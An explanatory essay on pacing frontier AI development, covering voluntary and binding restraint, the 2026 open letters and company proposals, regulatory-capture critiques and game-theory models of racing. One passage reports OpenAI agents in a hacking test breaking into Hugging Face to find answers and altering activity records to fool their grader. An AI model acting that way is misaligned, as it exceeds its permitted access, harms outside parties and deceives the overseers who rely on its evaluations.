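# Voluntary Restraint and Regulation as Ways to Pace Fast-Moving Technologies

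## What does it mean to pace a technology, and who can impose the pace?

Pacing a technology means deliberately slowing its advance so that safety work and oversight can keep up, without ending its development. People did this long before the word came into use. Molecular biologists held off certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 while they worked out the risks, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals. In artificial intelligence, the word caught on in July 2026, when employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the American think tank Institute for Progress, count more than 1,300 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development.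 As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The AI frontier is the highest capability that developers have reached so far, and a frontier model is a model at or near it. Developers begin by pretraining the model, which means running a huge dataset through it until it has its basic abilities. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Further training and safety tests follow. A company has to split its compute, meaning its chips and the calculating they do, between serving customers with finished models and building the next one.

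Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems and, in its full form, involves no humans. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in November 2026 that models could not yet do this on their own but might soon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

### What counts as pacing

People who favour pacing AI disagree somewhat about what they want to slow. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when developers create AIs above a specified capability level within a given jurisdiction. Fist and Khan focus more narrowly on slowing progress toward fully automated AI research. Under either definition, existing models would remain on sale. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that if companies stopped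 building more powerful models tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as before.

A ban differs from pacing because it has no planned end. A moratorium can be one way of pacing, since it halts a defined activity for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. The AI Futures Project, for example, treats a temporary pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. If nobody can ever meet the condition, the moratorium is a ban in practice. A developer can also pace its work without halting it, by putting less compute into new models.

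Delaying a model's release is not clearly pacing, because the company can still use the model in-house, including to build the next one. Fist and Khan observe that AI companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. A longer delay widens that gap and might not slow the frontier much, except through lost revenue. In Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026, only the six-week delay to the early training of its next model is clearly pacing. The announcement, which Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also included a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

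Safety requirements do not always limit speed either. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, a figure that the AI Futures Project cites for comparison. A manufacturer that meets this standard can release new aircraft as quickly as it likes. Rodriguez describes an equivalent for AI, which she calls a checkpoint. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, its developer must show that it can keep the model under control before making it more powerful. A developer that can show this immediately loses little time, whereas a speed limit slows everyone, including developers whose models have passed every test. This difference shrinks when nobody knows how to pass the checkpoint. Rodriguez thinks today's safety tests are too weak to prove much, and if she is right, a checkpoint that required real proof might stop development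 for years.

### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can still steer a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". In another passage, reproduced in Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018), he blamed the way a technology becomes embedded in the economy and society. Cars are a fair example. Americans had millions of them on the road before a scientist traced Los Angeles smog to their exhaust in the 1950s, and by then whole cities depended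 on driving.

Pacing is an attempt to lengthen a technology's early period, so that people learn about its harms while it is still easy to control. If they learn about harms mostly from wide use, which Collingridge thought was typical, a pause before wide use will teach them little. A pause is much more useful if laboratory tests or small trials can reveal the harms.

The bleakest reading of Collingridge, that nobody can ever control a technology in time, doesn't survive a look at the record. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, though for varying reasons:

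- With ordinary pollution, regulators usually understood the chemistry even when the machines were new.
- With nuclear power and airliners, nobody could fully work out how a disaster might unfold, so engineers built in layers of redundant safeguards, and competent organisations ran the systems.
- With risky biology experiments, experts could not agree on whether the danger was real, but control was fairly easy because researchers depend on public funding and form a small, tightly connected community.

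In the pollution cases, regulators let the harm grow and then caught up with it. That counts as success only if the damage doesn't suddenly become irreversible in the meantime.

AI doesn't fit any of these groups neatly. The same article lists it among technologies so loosely defined that regulators will struggle to draw a sensible boundary around them. But Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it leverage. So knowledge of AI is poor, but control may be easier than the vagueness of the term "AI" suggests, at least for the largest models.

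Collingridge's advice went beyond slowing down. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that people can correct later, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), find that his dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power, and argue that changes in how science and innovation work have put all of them in doubt.

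Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is concerned with how quickly lawmakers, regulators and courts act. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he defines the "pacing problem" as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In the Microsoft antitrust case, for example, a US appeals court in 2001 was judging conduct that was six years old, and the products in dispute were already out of date.

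The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of its governance. Pacing would close that gap by slowing the technology, whereas Marchant would rather speed up governance. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, and that many of its risks fall outside every existing agency's remit. He therefore turns to soft law, meaning standards, codes and principles without legal force. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he acknowledges that soft law is flawed but suggests that it may still be better than the alternatives.

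Amodei published an essay in June 2026 on the same gap between AI's progress and public policy, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside it. By November, he was saying that only law could ensure widespread compliance, UA.News reports. Marchant seems right that soft law is quicker to write than legislation, but that is not evidence that companies will follow a voluntary code.

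### Alone or together, by choice or by law

Carlsmith distinguishes "individual" restraint, which one actor can exercise alone, from "collective" restraint, in which several actors slow down because of some interaction with each other or with an outside body such as a regulator. Individual restraint might mean "burning a lead", where a developer who is ahead uses its lead time for safety work, or dropping out of the race and accepting that others will pass.

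His collective category contains both informal agreements and laws, which differ greatly in how easily a participant can withdraw, so it helps to separate voluntary from binding restraint. Restraint is voluntary if no law obliges the party to slow down and the party may resume when it chooses. It is binding if a public authority sets the rule and can punish a breach or forbid the activity. The two distinctions are independent, which gives four combinations.

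| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | Anthropic delays the training of its next model | The US government suspends its funding of certain risky virus experiments |
| **Coordinated** | Biologists hold off gene-splicing experiments in 1974 | States ban chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The funding moratorium covered gain-of-function studies, which aimed to make very lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. Researchers who depended on federal money could not decide for themselves when to restart. The moratorium did not legally prevent privately funded laboratories from doing the work, although *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that private researchers tend to follow the lead of public agencies.

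Coordination alone doesn't make restraint binding. The biologists of 1974 acted together, but no statute required them to. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). No law required that either, and any of them could change its position at any time. Endorsing a slower pace is also not the same as slowing down. Companies may also pause at around the same time without any apparent agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter.

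Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, show how the same scheme can be voluntary or required by law. A developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause related work as well. The scheme can rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. The steps are much the same in each version, but the versions differ in whether a developer who dislikes the result can ignore it.

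The label also depends on which rivals one counts. An American law that slowed every American AI company would put those companies under a common rule, meaning one limit that applies to every competitor at the same time. From China's perspective, the United States would be slowing down alone. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because resolving coordination problems among private actors is one of a state's ordinary jobs. He expects the hard part to be international.

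### Who writes the rule, and who can drop it

"Voluntary" and "binding" are still broad labels. A private decision and a signed industry code are both voluntary, but a company can abandon a private decision without anybody noticing. The table below compares typical versions of the usual forms of restraint.

| Form | Who writes the rule? | Who checks it? | What follows a breach? | Who can withdraw it? |
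|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private decision | The company or laboratory | Its own managers | Nothing outside the company | Its managers, quietly |
| Public commitment | The company | Staff, journalists, any evaluator it admits | Damage to its reputation | The company, in public |
| Industry code | A trade body or group of firms | The trade body or its auditor | Criticism, perhaps expulsion | Members jointly; any one of them by leaving |
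| Condition of public funding | The funding agency | The agency | Loss of the money | The agency or the government |
| Statute | The legislature, often with a regulator | The regulator and the courts | Fines, orders to stop, sometimes prosecution | The legislature |
| Treaty | The negotiating states | Inspectors, or the states themselves | Protest, sanctions, retaliation | Any state that exits |

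Public commitments seem weakest in how easily companies can withdraw them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training under certain conditions. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given how rapidly AI was advancing, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also objects more broadly that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes.

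Checking compliance is separate from enforcing it, and a voluntary promise can allow fairly good checks. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, Reuters reports. This gives outsiders a way to find out whether the company keeps its word, but no power to make it do so. Conversely, a statute with severe penalties may achieve little if the regulator can't check what happens inside data centres. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors with extensive internal access to check how companies use their compute.

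Conditions on public funding worked in biology because the scientists needed the money. They look like a poor tool for frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, and no research council grant would make much difference to a company with that much money.

Treaties count as binding, but no world government enforces them, so a state that breaks one answers only to other states. Carlsmith thinks treaties, international inspectors and export controls could all help restrain AI. He is much less sure that a world authority with the power to enforce the rules would be desirable, even if it made AI safer, because of the dangers of concentrating that much power.

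## Why do people call for coordinated pacing?

In 2023, most of the people asking AI companies to slow down were outsiders. By the summer of 2026, they included chief executives and chief scientists of those companies. The insiders have asked for less than the outsiders did, but they have far more control over how fast AI develops.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first call for coordinated pacing to attract wide attention. The open letter's 31,810 signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies before, but no leading lab paused its training.

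In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with it. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He seems right about the laboratory work, but a pause might still have given lawmakers a head start.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. One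 signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban rather than a temporary pause. Strictly speaking, it is a moratorium because it has conditions for ending, but neither condition comes with a clear test.

The public may lean the same way. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% wanted proof before anyone developed superhuman AI, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These figures are second-hand and predate the AI incidents of 2026.

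"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

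The signatories agreed on building the means to slow down, but not on whether to use them. Among the OpenAI signatories, Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, Leo Gao thought that survival depended on one, and Micah Carroll wanted to keep open the option of an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz approves of the letter's vagueness because it attracted more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objects to it. He suspects that the public takes "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories mean human extinction. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down, but it doesn't reliably show how many would slow down today.

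Amodei did call for slowing down now, in his September essay. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, meaning AI programs that act without constant supervision, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were taking a hacking test. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, they broke into the platform because they believed it held some of the answers, then altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. Amodei proposed three steps:

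1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, the means to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

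Altman promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, supported the essay too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without necessarily slowing development.

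### The reasons they give

Amodei mainly argues that safety research has fallen behind capability and that extra time would now be useful. Today's models cheat and deceive in ways researchers can study directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for alignment, which means getting models to reliably do what people intend. He also worries that a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

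A year or two may be far too little time. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international deal. A year might help a lot if researchers mainly need more hours with current models. But one of the letter's signatories at Google DeepMind points out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Solving that problem might require a scientific breakthrough, which nobody can schedule.

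AI makes the shortage of time worse by speeding up AI research. It also speeds up safety research, and safety would not fall further behind if both sped up equally. But people still have to read the results, argue over them and decide whether to trust a model, and they don't get much faster at this. Better research tools also make each month of delay more valuable. Mowshowitz quotes one commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers. He now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome.

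Institutions also need time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Jason Wolfe, who signed the letter at OpenAI, wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI, and says this requires companies to disclose much more about training and internal use. But extra time doesn't guarantee that legislators will act. In October 2026, three and a half years after the first open letter, Congress still had not passed a federal AI law, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes.

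These are all reasons to slow down, but they don't explain why companies should do it together. The signatories of the July letter wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. A company could therefore sincerely fear what it is building and keep building it while asking for a rule that stops everyone.

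### The motives that critics suspect

A company that wanted to hold back its competitors would ask for much the same rule. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

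When regulation favors large companies, it is usually because compliance has fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits and a startup cannot. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product causes, and the article treats the omission of liability from Amodei's essay as telling. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded to Congress in 2018 that a company as large as his had the resources to comply with new rules, while a smaller, new one might struggle, in remarks quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

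This argument doesn't fit Anthropic's own proposals very well. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules in the company's June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. A startup would be exempt until it grew past these thresholds. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor because it gives away models that compete with Anthropic's, but Meta could afford an audit, since Townhall also reports that it made over $60 billion in profit last year.

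Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. The Accenture contract looks like the more direct conflict of interest, because it gives Accenture a large financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. Neither arrangement proves that any evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic, but both are good reasons to let someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators.

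Some also suspect that the companies want mild rules to head off harsh ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in early September 2026. Five days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published an essay calling for mandatory national rules. He said that the "policy window" was open for now and that OpenAI intended to use it. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, published by Malone News, an opinion newsletter hostile to the campaign for pacing, describes this sequence. The timing is suggestive, but the Hugging Face attack had also just given everyone a new reason to want rules.

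The best evidence for this suspicion is a draft bill that leaked in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the bill in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need a judge's order. The bill would also override certain state laws, including some in California. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that AI-powered fraud would not count as a danger, and that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first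 half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Some of the angriest critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill want AI regulated more strictly. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin argued that the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does, partly because state courts would lose powers to halt a dangerous model. Alex Bores pointed out that Anthropic, in its June framework, had opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals, and that the bill was weaker than the framework.

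Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, was kinder. He called the bill pretty reasonable and more than other leading labs had offered, though weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. He also suggested another explanation for the narrow shutdown power: a company might not trust the current administration to use a broad one fairly. That worry is plausible, since Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, but it is still about Anthropic's own position. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei was opposing broad preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, by the end of November. Even so, the draft bill is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than any family connection.

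The last ground for suspicion is the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed within three months of Amodei's first pacing essay, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Dave Karpf remarks that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not concerned enough to delay the listing. Some cynics go further and think the warnings are advertising, meant to imply that an AI capable of ending humanity must also be capable of office work.

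Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that all such stories are clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He adds that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he founded Anthropic. That is strong evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell shares, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's lobbyists ignored its business interests when they drafted a bill, since people can sincerely believe in a danger and still favour the remedy that costs them least.

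### What slowing down would cost

The case against pacing doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If AI will do as much good as its developers expect, each year of delay would postpone those benefits, and more people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his essay opens with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

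Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would lower the chance of human extinction. For a rough calculation, suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death in the world, or about 60 million a year. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. A reduction of that size may seem plausible to someone who puts the chance at 10%, but someone who thinks it is close to zero, or that companies would waste the extra year, should oppose the delay.

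A temporary slowdown could also become permanent. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Sacks makes a similar complaint about testing models before release, which he calls a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that China will win while American models wait to be tested.

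Trump takes much the same view. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces" and answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold China back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects an outright pause, partly because he also fears losing to China.

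Sacks also argues that AI companies will slow down by themselves when it makes sense to. He thinks the market already punishes them for unreliable models, and that they face enormous product liability if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack. These pressures may work for ordinary accidents, but they work less well for a catastrophe, because courts award damages afterwards and no company can pay out more than it is worth.

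### Telling sincere motives from strategic ones

A company's call for a rule that binds everyone reveals little about its motives, since it might make that call out of fear of the technology or to gain an advantage. Sacks proposed a better test the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already lead the field, so they should "go ahead" and slow down without anyone's permission. If they didn't, he would conclude that they had only wanted regulatory capture.

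Anthropic has since delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, which counts in its favour on Sacks's test. But outsiders can infer little about motive from a sacrifice that customers reward, and Sacks also said that trading some power for reliability was simply good business after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with some good decisions that required sacrifice, some bad ones, and some where the company had little choice.

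Better evidence that a company means what it says would be actions that otherwise make no commercial sense. Anthropic, for example, could back state laws stricter than its own proposals, accept liability for catastrophic harm, or keep to a slower pace after a rival had overtaken it. Support from people whose employers stand to lose is also evidence of sincerity. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter, which weakens the theory that pacing is a scheme against companies like Meta.

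Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself, even if its leaders are sincere. Karpf thinks their sincerity matters less than who holds the power. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

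A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. According to Malone News, the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection before the 1906 inspection law because it had reopened European markets to American meat. The packers also got taxpayers to cover the inspectors' costs, and the law extended the burden of compliance to their smaller competitors. The newsletter rightly treats this as a warning about regulatory capture, but meat inspection was still worth having, and Congress could have made the packers pay for it, as the bill's sponsor, Senator Albert Beveridge, wanted. Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock fears that without government licensing, the evaluators would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. Congress could keep the evaluations but have a public agency choose the evaluators.

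## Why does a company find it hard to slow down alone?

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pacing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Axios described the AI labs' position as this kind of prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to pace wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

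Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes hold back, because each can punish the other for racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the usual conditions for this: the players are patient, the game has no last round, and everyone can see what everyone else does. AI companies may not meet these conditions, since a company that expects one decisive winner also expects the game to end, and it can hide much of what it trains.

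### From a race to an assurance game

A catastrophe would hurt the company that raced as well as the one that paced, but the table leaves this out. Suppose this shared danger lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and, for simplicity, the other payoffs stay the same. If B paces, A now gets 3 by pacing and 2.5 by racing, so mutual pacing is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a company that paces alone still gets nothing.

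Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company wants to pace if it is sure enough that the other will. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from pacing and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so pacing is better only when p is above 0.8. A company that is 70% sure its rival will pace would still race, even though it prefers mutual pacing to every other outcome.

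The heads of AI companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in the second table, which has two stable outcomes. But a company in the first table could sincerely say the same thing, since it also prefers everyone pausing (3 each) to everyone racing (2 each), and then race anyway once its rivals had paused.

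Which table is more accurate depends on how dangerous racing is. A 2023 essay in Time argued that AI differs from a classic arms race because the AI itself may be the winner, in which case rushing could be the losing move. The answer also depends on how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and nobody has good measurements of either.

People may not respond very precisely to the size of a danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those who faced 60%. However, they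 were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one.

Falling behind also seemed to make players take more risks, but this result was fragile and came from an unplanned analysis. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a shared danger would make people more careful.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the formal version of this argument for AI. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if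 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the expected loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

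With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the same two teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This result may not justify secrecy in practice, because each team in the model chooses its safety level only once and can't reward a rival for being careful or punish it for being reckless.

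### When two firms would pace without a law

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a race) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are below the threshold, but once the more advanced firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α when it advances at full speed and falls at a smaller rate β when its rival does.

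Suppose that the firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g without any risk, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). With a discount rate r on future profits, joint pacing is worth this much to each firm, per unit of its current profit:

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh sum up that danger in an "effective hazard", λ, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual risk. Joint racing is then worth:

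1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no bigger than the second, which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing together, and the right side is the growth that they give up.

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the condition requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5. A second, higher cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here. Above it, always racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth but still faces its rival's.

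| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What is stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Only pacing |

The middle row is the assurance game again. Both firms would be better off pacing, but either might race because it expects the other to.

In the paper's example, with a hazard of 0.9, one firm is slightly ahead (by 0.1 units of capability) and paces until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the first firm resumes racing and ends up with 0.340, compared with the 0.345 it would have had by racing all along. If the rival paces after catching up, the same formulas give the first firm about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worth a try if the rival has more than about a 17% chance of following. This threshold is much lower than the 80% in the assurance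 game above because this slowdown is short and the firm can reverse it.

With the same numbers, however, a firm more than about 0.3 units ahead would do better to race forever than to wait for its rival, even if it were certain that the rival would then pace. The leader can do the most to slow the frontier, but if its lead is large, it also has the most to lose by doing so.

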